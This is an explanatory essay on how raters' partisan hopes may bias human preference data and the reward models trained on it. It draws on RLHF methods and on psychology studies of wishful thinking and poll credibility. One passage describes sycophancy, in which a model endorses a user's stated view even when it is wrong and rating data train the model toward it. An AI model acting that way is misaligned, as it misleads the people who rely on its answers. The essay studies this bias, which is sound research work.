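# Partisan desirability bias in human ratings of AI answers and its effect on reward models

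## How ratings train a model, and what desirability bias is

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The companies use thousands of these choices to train the model toward the kind of answer raters pick. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Desirability bias means giving a claim more credit because one wants it to be true. If raters have this bias, the trained model may learn it.

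A mirrored pair is two answers to the same prompt that differ only in the side they favour. For the prompt "Who will win the election?", asked a month before polling day, one answer might forecast a narrow Democratic win, citing state polls, past turnout and the economy. The other would forecast a narrow Republican win, with equally strong evidence and the same length and tone. If a few hundred Democrats and a few hundred Republicans judged the pair only on how well each answer argues its case, both groups would choose the Democratic forecast about equally often. If instead 65% of the Democrats and 35% of the Republicans chose it (invented figures), the partisan gap would be 30 percentage points. Each group would be leaning toward its congenial answer, the one that favours the outcome it hopes for. Several different habits of thought could produce this gap, so the gap alone isn't enough to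 explain why each group leans that way.

### From a choice to a trained model

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked competing outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores instead. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of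 "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. They left open how such models perform on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour, which surely include questions about a contested election.

For the election question, the model produces two different answers, and a rater reads both and chooses one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that teams commonly reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one, not that it is correct, and nobody can check whether a forecast is correct on the day it is rated.

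The recorded choices make up the preference data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an analyst typically gets the prompts, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and only sometimes an identifier for the rater. That list doesn't include the rater's party or the outcome the rater hoped for.

The reward model comes next. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number. Most teams fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

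P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks y over y′. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding five points to every score changes no predictions.

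The formula can also be inverted to turn a choice rate into a score difference. If raters pick y with probability p, the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of p. A rate of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 1.10 and 90% gives 2.20. Among Democrats, 65% chose the Democratic forecast, which gives ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62. A reward model trained only on the Democrats' ratings would therefore score that forecast 0.62 higher than its equally well-argued counterpart.

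Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each recorded choice, Lambert gives the loss as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. If raters choose answer A over answer B in 65 of 100 comparisons, the total loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.65. Real datasets seldom repeat one pair a hundred times, so the reward model has to generalise from what the chosen answers have in common across many pairs. This is how a preference about one forecast could become a preference about a kind of forecast.

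Collecting more ratings reduces some effects of individual raters' quirks but not others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score depend on the rater's state s as well as on the answer, so the reward model fits an average over all the states in the pool. If states vary at random around a stable judgment, their effect fades as labels accumulate, but if they shift scores persistently in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift. Their paper is about stress, and it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measured effect yet. The same algebra applies if s stands for what a rater hopes. Whether the hopes of Democrats and Republicans cancel out then depends on who is in the pool.

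The final step is policy training, "policy" being the engineers' word for the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new answer probabilities, π, have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training can move the model further from the starting model to raise the score.

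Some teams skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative that trains the language model on the raters' choices, so any bias in those choices reaches the model directly. Many teams also replace some human raters with AI judges. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, though the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much a bias in human ratings matters for any particular current model.

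### Desirability bias and its neighbours

Psychologists define desirability bias as a tendency to "assign greater weight to information that is desirable versus undesirable" (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017, *The Heart Trumps the Head*). A 2019 paper, *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, used a computational model to study the process. People stopped gathering evidence sooner when it pointed to a conclusion they wanted, because they started out closer to that conclusion and because each piece of evidence for it moved them further than a piece against it. The effect of the starting point alone would shrink as evidence came in, but unequal weighting is more troublesome because more evidence can increase the error.

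Applied to ratings, this suggests that a rater will find the polls convincing in the forecast they like and look for flaws in the polls in the other one. This is an inference, because Tappin and colleagues measured how far people revised their own forecasts. They warn that evaluating information is a different task, which they did not directly examine, and rating an answer is much closer to that task.

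Several other causes can produce the same recorded choice. They are easier to tell apart with the example of one rater, a Republican who hopes the Republican wins but expects the Democrat to.

*Confirmation bias* is giving more credit to a claim because one already believes it. If a rater hopes the Republican will win but expects the Democrat to, confirmation bias favours the Democratic forecast and desirability bias favours the Republican one. If a rater expects the hoped-for candidate to win, both biases favour the same answer, and we can't tell from the rater's choice which one influenced it. Tappin and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two, and they designed their experiment around voters who hoped for one result but expected another, such as Trump supporters in 2016 who thought Clinton would win. Anyone who collects preference data can use the same approach by asking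 raters beforehand whom they want to win and, separately, whom they expect to win.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse the view a user has stated or implied, even when that view is wrong. Suppose the prompt reads "The Democrats have this in the bag, don't they?" and one answer agrees. The Republican rater might still choose it, against his own hope, because it seems kinder to the person who asked. Choices like that train the model to be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues stress that the rater bias behind sycophancy can favour agreement with both Democratic and Republican users in the same dataset, so it isn't a lean toward one side of a debate. Desirability bias, by contrast, favours the answer the rater hopes is true, whichever way the prompt leans.

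When the rater also wrote the prompt, an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. This arrangement is called author-coupled rating. It is fairly common, since chatbot users do it whenever they get two answers to a question they asked and click on the better one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled data produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than data from independent raters, but they did not test this.

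*Social desirability bias*, which is easily confused with desirability bias, is the tendency to give answers that look good to others. The Republican might pick the Democratic forecast because he thinks the company that pays him considers it the respectable answer, or because he worries that a string of Republican picks will look partisan. Social desirability bias can therefore keep a rater's hopes from showing up in the data.

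A *difference of values* alone is not a bias. Two raters who compare answers to "Should the state raise its minimum wage?" may choose differently because one cares more about low-paid workers and the other about small employers, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. This case differs from the election forecast in what the rater is asked to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some matter, and raters who have some authority over how the system should behave. What a rater wants is irrelevant when the task is to supply evidence about who will win an election, but it may be exactly what the designers need to know when the task is to help decide how a chatbot should talk about wages.

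### When the stakes are personal

People hope for things besides their party's success. A patient with advanced cancer who asks a chatbot whether more treatment is possible, then compares a guarded answer with a more hopeful one, has far more at stake than most voters do. No experiment seems to have tested this case with AI answers, but Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) tested a similar one with human doctors in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*. They showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each, in which an actor playing a doctor spoke to another patient whose treatment options had run out. Both doctors made five empathetic statements and held the same posture. One said explicitly that no further treatment was available, while the other added vague remarks about possible future treatment if the patient grew stronger.

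Afterwards 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one and 21 had no preference. Of those with a preference, 72% chose the more optimistic doctor, which a Bradley-Terry reward model would turn into a score difference of 0.95. Part of this may be a reasonable liking for gentleness in a doctor. That explanation fits the trust ratings less well: 63 patients rated the doctor trustworthy after the more optimistic message and 39 after the other. The messages weren't perfectly matched, because the more optimistic one contained extra material. The researchers had also told the patients that the messages did not reflect their own illness. Patients tended to favour whichever doctor they saw second, so the researchers had randomised the order, as anyone who shows raters pairs of answers should.

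*How outcome prediction could affect patient decision making in knee replacements* reports a similar pattern in interviews with knee-surgery patients. Patients were willing to become more confident after a good prediction but unwilling to lower their expectations after a poor one. One explained that he was "a pretty healthy guy". Interviews can't measure the size of such an effect, but they give a sense of how reasonable it feels to the people who show it.

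### Two questions

People who rate AI answers may favor the answer they hope is true. If they do, asking them what they expect instead might help. Nearly all preference data come from own-choice questions, in which raters say which answer is better. In an expectation question, raters predict what will happen or what other people will judge, as in "Which of these forecasts will turn out closer to the result?" or "Which answer would most people find more accurate?" Coyne lists a question of the second kind, about what "most people" would find offensive, as one way to get evidence from raters, but not as a remedy for wishful ratings.

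Evidence on the first question can come from psychology and from the ratings themselves. The second question connects RLHF research with citizen forecasting, in which election researchers ask voters who they think will win rather than whom they will vote for. These two literatures have had little to do with each other, and RLHF researchers are only now applying even the general lessons of survey research. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often produce answers without holding any real opinion, something behavioural scientists have documented for sixty years. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's survey of earlier work covers rater identity, sycophancy and the over-optimisation of reward models, but not election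 surveys.

No published experiment appears to have asked raters an expectation question and then trained a reward model on their answers. The case for this remedy comes from elections, which, unlike most rating tasks, eventually produce a result that the answers can be checked against.

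## When a partisan difference in ratings is an error

Suppose a company finds a 30-point partisan gap in its ratings of election forecasts. Whether the gap is an error depends on what the company wanted to learn. If it wanted to know which forecast makes the better case, at least one group of raters has judged badly. If it wanted to know which answers people like, it has learned that Democrats and Republicans like different ones, which may be true and useful. Anyone who collects ratings therefore has to decide what the ratings should measure before looking for bias in them.

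### Three jobs a rater might have

Each of Coyne's three models gives a different reason why a rater's choice should count. Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer. A good rater picks what the designers would have picked, and the designers can overrule any rater they disagree with. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because its researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when they chose contractors.

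When ratings serve as *evidence*, raters know something the designers don't, and their answers are a reason to believe it. It may be a plain fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a fact about the public, such as whether people are offended when a chatbot repeats the swear words in a pop song. Coyne reads a 2022 Anthropic project this way because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter the workers by how often they agreed.

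Under *authority*, raters help decide how the chatbot should behave, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if they can't show it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater doesn't have this authority, but a randomly chosen group that represents the public might, if the company agrees to give it that role.

Each model calls for different raters, different questions and a different way of combining the answers. The recommendations and sample questions here are Coyne's:

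| Model | Whom to choose | A question that fits | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgments | "Which best fits company policy?" | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Majority vote is often defensible |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Keep the percentages |
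| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Majority voting can amplify raters' partisan hopes. Suppose a pool of raters is 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, and each group prefers its own side's forecast by 65 to 35. Then 53% of raters choose the Democratic forecast, but it wins a majority vote about 56% of the time with five randomly chosen raters and about 73% of the time with 101. The usual argument for majority votes on factual questions is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a larger group is more likely to be right if its members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But if raters lean toward the forecast most of the pool hopes for, a larger group is more likely to choose that forecast whether or not it is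 right.

Companies can also mix the three jobs without noticing. InstructGPT's instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater can't tell from that whether to apply company policy, the public's standards or a personal view. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree. The vagueness could also produce a partisan gap without any bias, if one party's supporters mostly guessed what the company wanted while the other's mostly said what they thought. Coyne advises collecting separate ratings for separate qualities and choosing a model for each. That suits political prompts, since a single answer about an election can contain a forecast, several facts and an opinion.

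### Four kinds of question

Under the extension model, a partisan gap is always an error. The designers have one view of each pair, so if Democrats and Republicans choose at different rates, at least one group is departing from that view. Under the other two models, whether a gap is an error depends on the question.

The easiest case to audit is a forecast that events will eventually settle, such as an answer to "Who will win the election?" It is natural to treat ratings of these forecasts as evidence about facts, because raters' votes can't make a forecast come true. If the company asks which answer in a mirrored pair argues its case better, a partisan gap is an error, since the two cases are equally strong by construction. If it asks which forecast is more likely to come true, a gap may or may not be an error, because raters may know things that neither answer mentions. The election will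 show which forecast was right, but one result is weak evidence about the raters, because unlikely things happen. With a few hundred forecasts of different races, the company could check whether raters picked their own side's forecast more often than it came true.

When the correct answer is already known, a partisan difference in ratings is plainly an error, and the company should immediately use the known answer instead of taking a vote. Millar (2023) cites a December 2021 poll in which 91% of Democrats called Joe Biden's 2020 victory "probably" or "definitely" legitimate, while 71% of Republicans called it probably or definitely illegitimate. "Legitimate" is a looser word than "won", so some of those Republicans may have objected to the voting rules and not to the count. Suppose, though, that raters chose between a correct and an incorrect answer about the result in the same proportions.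 In a pool split evenly between the parties, at most 60% would choose the correct answer, and a reward model would score it at most 0.41 higher than the incorrect one. In a pool that was two-thirds Republican, the correct answer would lose this advantage.

Coyne nevertheless uses the 2020 election as an example of authority. Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won or refuses to answer, even though there is a fact of the matter. Ratings can give the public that say only if the company asks raters whether the chatbot should answer and, separately, which answer is correct. Otherwise, a rater who prefers a refusal to a correct answer may think chatbots should stay out of politics or may just dislike reading that Biden won, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

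Ratings can also overstate how mistaken raters' beliefs are. Shen, Sood and Weitzel found that common features of commercial survey questions inflate the partisan gap in beliefs by 40%, partly by leading people who don't know the answer to give one anyway. A rating screen that forces a choice between two answers probably has a similar effect. Some people may also pick a claim they know is false because they would like it to be true. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* calls this "cheerleading" and distinguishes it from sincere belief.

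Errors are harder to identify when the facts are disputed. Suppose two answers to "Did the new gun law reduce homicides?" cite different studies and reach opposite conclusions. The question is still factual, so the company should look for raters who can judge the studies. But if those raters split by party, the company has no agreed answer to check their ratings against and can't tell which side is wrong. It could show raters the same study with its conclusion reversed. If Democrats call the method sound when the study finds that the law worked and weak when it finds the opposite, that looks like bias, although critics of this research dispute exactly this kind of evidence.

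"Should the state require a licence to buy a handgun?" is a value question. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne allows ratings to be treated as extension or authority, but not as evidence. Under authority, the company recruits raters to represent the public, so if their views are stable, the partisan gap is a signal of public disagreement. Removing it would mean ignoring one side's views.

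### The case that the gap is rational

There is a serious objection to treating a gap on forecasts or disputed facts as desirability bias. It runs as follows:

1. Supporters of different parties follow different news, so they start with different beliefs.
2. A reasonable person judges a new claim partly by how well it fits what they already believe.
3. Claims that favour a person's party usually fit that person's existing beliefs as well.
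4. So Democrats and Republicans can rate the same answer differently even if their hopes have no influence on their judgment.

People rely on the second step all the time, though it may sound like an excuse for stubbornness. If a thermometer reads 45°C on a snowy day, a sensible person concludes that the thermometer is broken.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how far apart two careful people can end up. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, give the example of someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true and then hears "TRUE" from a source that is right two times in three. That person should move to 75%:

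(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

By the same formula, someone who started at 30% should move to only 46%. If the statement is "The Democrat will win", the first person now thinks it is probably true and the second thinks it is probably false. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, and their log-odds rose by the same amount, ln 2 (about 0.69). If most Democrats were like the first person and most Republicans like the second, there would be a large partisan gap without any bias.

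In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, the same three researchers (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) used this point to criticize much of the existing evidence. In one common kind of experiment, participants judge identical research methods that lead either to a conclusion their party likes or to one it dislikes. The researchers argue that swapping the conclusion changes both what participants want to believe and how well the conclusion fits what they already believed, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected their judgment. A mirrored pair is an experiment of this kind and has the same weakness.

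*Bayesian or biased?* reports two studies, with 501 and 1,004 American adults, in which participants rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half the statements favoured each party, and half in each set were true. After each rating, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which was correct two times in three, and they later rated the statements again. The researchers compared each second rating with the one Bayes' rule required, given the first. They found little sign that people adjusted their ratings too much after feedback that favoured their party or too little after feedback that didn't.

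That result supports the objection, but it applies only partly to ratings of AI answers. The researchers avoided the most entrenched issues, such as gun control, and they suggest this may be why they saw so little bias. Their study, like the 2017 study of voters' forecasts, also measured people's beliefs rather than their judgments of the information. These can differ. In a 1987 experiment that the paper recounts, women who drank a lot of coffee were unusually critical of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A reward model trained on their judgments would have learned from their criticism of the research without any data on how their beliefs changed.

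Even where the objection holds, the ratings can still be wrong. Someone who has heard only from sources that say the 2020 election was stolen may be reasoning well from what he knows, but his ratings will still train the reward model to favor a false claim. The cause of the partisan difference matters for choosing a remedy. Asking raters what they expect might narrow a gap that comes from Democrats and Republicans hoping for different things, but if they already expect different things, their answers will just record that difference.

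### Telling hope from prior belief

The simplest evidence of desirability bias comes from raters who want different candidates to win but agree on each candidate's chances. If Democrats and Republicans all give the Democrat a 60% chance but still tend to prefer forecasts that favor their own side, their beliefs about who will win can't explain the difference. Other differences in knowledge still might, such as which pollsters they have learned to trust. To rule those out, a researcher has to control either what raters believe or what they hope for.

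Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, controlled belief. Participants guessed the answers to factual questions, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their guess. It came from either a source that was always right or a source that was always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was that the source was the truthful one. In Thaler's model, their trust in the message is

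log-odds of trust = log-odds of p + ln[P(message | true source) / P(message | false source)] + φ · Δm

Here p is the trust they started with, and the second term is the evidence the message gives about the source, given their beliefs. In the last term, Δm is how much more they would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how much that preference affects their judgment. The objection from different knowledge concerns the first two terms, and desirability bias is the third. Participants had named a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, so each source was equally likely to send either message. This makes the second term zero, so someone with no preference between the messages should trust "above" and "below" equally.

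The roughly 1,000 participants trusted messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The difference was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics, and Thaler replicated the finding a year later. On these topics, people also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. This weakens the first step of the objection, because it suggests that people's starting beliefs come partly from earlier wishful thinking. The messages were statements without arguments, and Thaler inferred each person's hopes from their party. Still, a company could use the method by asking each rater to guess the Democratic vote share, then showing two equally well-argued answers, one with a figure above the rater's guess and one below it.

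In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) controlled participants' group identity instead, in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test and were then randomly assigned to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true. Because assignment was random, the teams did not differ in what they already knew about either country.

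Hubeny and colleagues separated how well people told true statements from false ones from how convinced they had to be before they answered "true". People needed less convincing when a statement favoured their own team. If the same thing happens when a rater compares two AI answers, it would work like a fixed bonus for the answer that favours the rater's side, which a reward model could easily learn. This is an inference, because the participants judged one short statement at a time. The study showed that an identity can shift people's judgments without any difference in knowledge, but not how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from identity. Knowledge may well account for much of that gap.

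Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found less effect of party than these experiments might suggest. They used real American ballot propositions and told some participants which party's politicians backed a proposition before they read reasons for and against it, and others afterwards. Everyone ended up with the same information, so a rational reader should reach the same opinion in either order. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came first, but it didn't. Participants did find reasons more persuasive when they matched their own party's position, but this could be rational if they sincerely thought their party backed better policies.

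A second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Ordinary rating is closer to the first experiment, because a rater doesn't have to defend either answer. Asking raters to justify each choice in writing may make rating more like the second experiment, though nobody seems to have tested this.

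## How people judge answers they want or do not want to be true

The studies most similar to rating AI answers are worse than others at separating what people want to be true from what they already believe. Tappin and colleagues separated the two in a 2016 experiment, but did not ask participants to rate evidence. Researchers who study opinion polls have asked people to rate evidence and to choose between two pieces of it, but did not control for what people expected. Studies of AI answers are newer, and most are about agreement with the user.

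### Changing a forecast

Before the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin and colleagues recruited 900 Americans online and asked whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Participants gave their expectation on a slider from Clinton (0) to Trump (100). About half of the people in the final analysis wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to, including 314 Trump supporters and 91 Clinton supporters. Tappin and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to read a short passage about national polls, with a bar chart, that pointed to either a Clinton win or a Trump win. Afterwards, participants gave their expectation on the slider again.

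The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave extreme results, which left 811. These people moved further toward the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. The effect of hope was modest, explaining about 4% of the variation in movement that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Confirmation bias didn't show up in this measure. People moved further when the polls contradicted their expectation, probably because many had started out nearly certain and had little room on the slider to move toward polls that agreed with them. Among the 370 people who had been less sure, it made almost no difference whether the polls confirmed their expectation, but hope still mattered, with a median shift of 3.1 points out of 100 after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones.

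At first the bias looked stronger among Trump supporters, but this difference also came mostly from participants who were already too confident to become more confident, and more of those supported Clinton. Without the most confident participants, the bias was similar in both groups, so it could roughly cancel out in an evenly split pool of raters.

The researchers randomly assigned the polls people saw, but not the candidate they wanted to win. Part of the result therefore comes from comparing Trump supporters and Clinton supporters who all expected Clinton to win and saw the same pro-Trump polls. These groups may have reacted differently because the Trump supporters were less sure Clinton would win, for reasons unrelated to wishful thinking. The researchers adjusted for how confident people said they were, which addresses some of this problem but probably not all of it.

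Ben Tappin told Dolan (2017), in an interview for *Trump and Clinton supporters accept new information*, that the study also tested "only bias in belief revision". A shift of two or three points in someone's forecast is a poor guide to how often they would pick one written forecast over another.

### Rating the poll itself

A news report of a poll, like an AI answer about an election, makes a claim and backs it with numbers and perhaps a method, and most readers can't check any of it. *All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (Madson and Hillygus, 2019) tested whether people's ratings of such a report depend on the poll's result.

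In a national survey in October 2016, researchers showed each participant one of two polls. Clinton led by 47% to 46% in one and by 51% to 42% in the other. Participants rated the poll's accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a credibility score. When Clinton led by nine points, her supporters rated the poll a little under one point more credible than Trump's supporters did. When she led by one point, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so a general distrust of polls among Trump supporters can't easily explain the result.

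Madson and Hillygus did not include a poll with a large Trump lead because no real poll at the time showed anything like it, and they worried that participants would find it outlandish. The nine-point Clinton lead they did use raises a milder form of the same worry. It may have seemed less plausible to Trump supporters, who perhaps expected a closer race, and the researchers compared people by whom they planned to vote for, not by whom they expected to win. They argue that their design rules out ordinary belief updating, but the two groups may still have judged the poll differently because they had different knowledge about the race.

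In their other experiment, in April 2017, they asked 600 people whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. They then showed them a poll in which the public supported the idea by 61% to 34%, opposed it by the same margin, or was almost evenly split. All three versions carried Gallup's name and the same description of methods. When the poll showed a clear majority for either side, people on that side found it more credible than their opponents did, by two to three points on the 13-point scale. In the evenly split poll, the difference was not significant. Because the effect appeared on both sides, it can't be explained by one side trusting Gallup more. But people who support a policy may also know more people who support it, which could make a favourable majority more believable to them.

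Unlike the previous two experiments, Kuru, Traugott and Pasek (2016), in *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased*, asked people to choose between two polls, as a rater would. They showed 299 people a news story about two polls of equal quality, with similar samples, margins of error and response rates. Clinton led by 49% to 43% in one, and Trump led by the same margin in the other. Asked which was more accurate, 70% correctly said that the two were equally accurate. The rest almost always chose the poll that favoured their own party.

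The size of the partisan gap in AI ratings would depend heavily on how a company handles raters like the 70% who saw that the polls were equally good. Many rating screens offer no "equally good" button. If those people had to choose and did so at random, half would pick their own side's poll. Adding the 30% who chose it anyway gives about 65% for each party's supporters, or a partisan gap of about 30 points. The gap would be larger if the company let raters mark ties but discarded them before training, because nearly all the remaining choices would be partisan. This arithmetic applies a survey result to AI ratings, where nobody has tested it.

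Kuru and colleagues also tested whether visible differences in quality reduce the bias. Another 320 people compared two polls of the race between Trump and Clinton, one with a large, representative sample and the other a low-quality online poll. The story quoted an expert who explained why the first was more likely to be accurate. Republicans and Democrats both rated the better poll as more accurate when it had their own candidate ahead, but rated the two polls as equally accurate when it had the other candidate ahead. So, on average, partisans didn't rate the worse poll above the better one even when they preferred its result. If raters treat AI answers in the same way, a well-argued answer that they don't want to be true would win less often than it should against a sloppy answer that they do, but it wouldn't usually lose.

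The published version of this research, Kuru, Pasek and Traugott's *When polls disagree*, reports more encouraging results. Partisan bias shrank when the polls differed in objective signs of quality, but the effect varied with education. More educated people were better at identifying the good poll, while less educated people became less biased without the same gain in accuracy. The experiment had more than 900 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* (2019). This implies that bias affects ratings most when two answers are about equally good. Two answers sampled from the same model often are, and a mirrored pair is equally good by design, so the gap is probably larger on mirrored pairs than on ordinary ones.

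### Giving people something to hope for

Experimenters can rule out differences in knowledge by randomly choosing who has a reason to want an outcome. For example, if a coin toss decides who wins money when a marked card comes up, the people who want the card know as much about the deck as everyone else. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) collected similar experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found surprisingly few.

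A large body of research shows that people tend to expect what they want. In 1932, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the presidency, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking may explain this pattern, but the two groups may also have known different things, and some voters may have switched to the candidate they thought would win.

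In a classic 1951 experiment, a psychologist told children what share of a deck of cards had pictures and asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults show a smaller bias. In a 1953 repeat, undergraduates predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it would gain them points and 48% of the time when it would lose them points.

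The combined results depend heavily on how the experimenter asked the question:

| Question | Event | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | Games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| How likely is it? | Games of chance | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| How likely is it? | Contests, real or hypothetical | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
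| Will it happen? | Contests or other real events | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

The odds ratio is the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it, divided by the odds that they predict it when they don't. At a ratio of 2.26, people predict an even-chance event 60% of the time when they want it and 40% when they don't. The statistic g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small. Wanting a card therefore had a clear effect on yes-or-no predictions and none on stated probabilities. Paying or urging people to be accurate made little difference to either.

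The contests gave mixed results. In one experiment, strangers divided into two teams for a dart game rated their own teammates' chances a few percentage points higher than the other team did. In another, people could win more money if their teammate beat an opponent at trivia. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. Overall, their predictions didn't lean toward the outcome they wanted. In a third, offering people a ticket for a $75 lottery if the stock market moved in a certain way had no detectable effect on their forecasts.

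In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), Krizan and Windschitl returned to the question of why yes-or-no questions bring out a bias that probability questions don't. They and their colleagues had repeated the card experiment with a computer asking the questions, in case the experimenter had been giving people hints, and still found the bias. When they offered similar rewards for particular answers to trivia questions, the bias almost disappeared, except on questions so difficult that both possible answers seemed equally plausible. Their explanation is that people who have to guess tend to guess in the direction they want. A yes-or-no question forces people who are unsure to guess, whereas a probability question lets them answer "50%".

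Choosing between two AI answers is much like answering the yes-or-no question. In Kuru and colleagues' study, 70% of respondents saw no difference in accuracy between the two polls. Suppose that, when forced to choose, they favored their own side 60% of the time, as people did with the cards. Each party's supporters would then choose their own side's poll about 72% of the time, and the partisan gap would grow from 30 points to 44. These figures are only illustrative, because liking a candidate may influence a guess more or less than a small prize does. Still, a large gap could come from raters who have no strong opinions about the answers, and it would then reflect the forced choice on the rating screen more than how Democrats and Republicans read forecasts.

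The missing effect on probabilities may not carry over to ratings of AI answers. Krizan and Windschitl note that people who make a forecast usually know they will find out whether it was right. They may hold back from predicting the outcome they want to avoid being wrong, to protect themselves from disappointment or because they're afraid of jinxing the result. People who judge how convincing an argument is rarely find out whether they were right, and Krizan and Windschitl consider the evidence for motivated reasoning in such judgments compelling. AI raters are usually in this position too, since a company that collects thousands of choices a week has little reason to tell each rater after an election how the forecasts turned out. The stakes in these experiments were also mostly small, and people care less about a marked card than a committed partisan cares about a presidential election or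 a patient about a prognosis.

### Ratings of AI answers

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of hope on ratings of AI answers, for example by showing mirrored pairs of answers to raters whose hopes differ from their expectations. The nearest study is a large project by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which instead examined how biased ordinary Americans think chatbots are.

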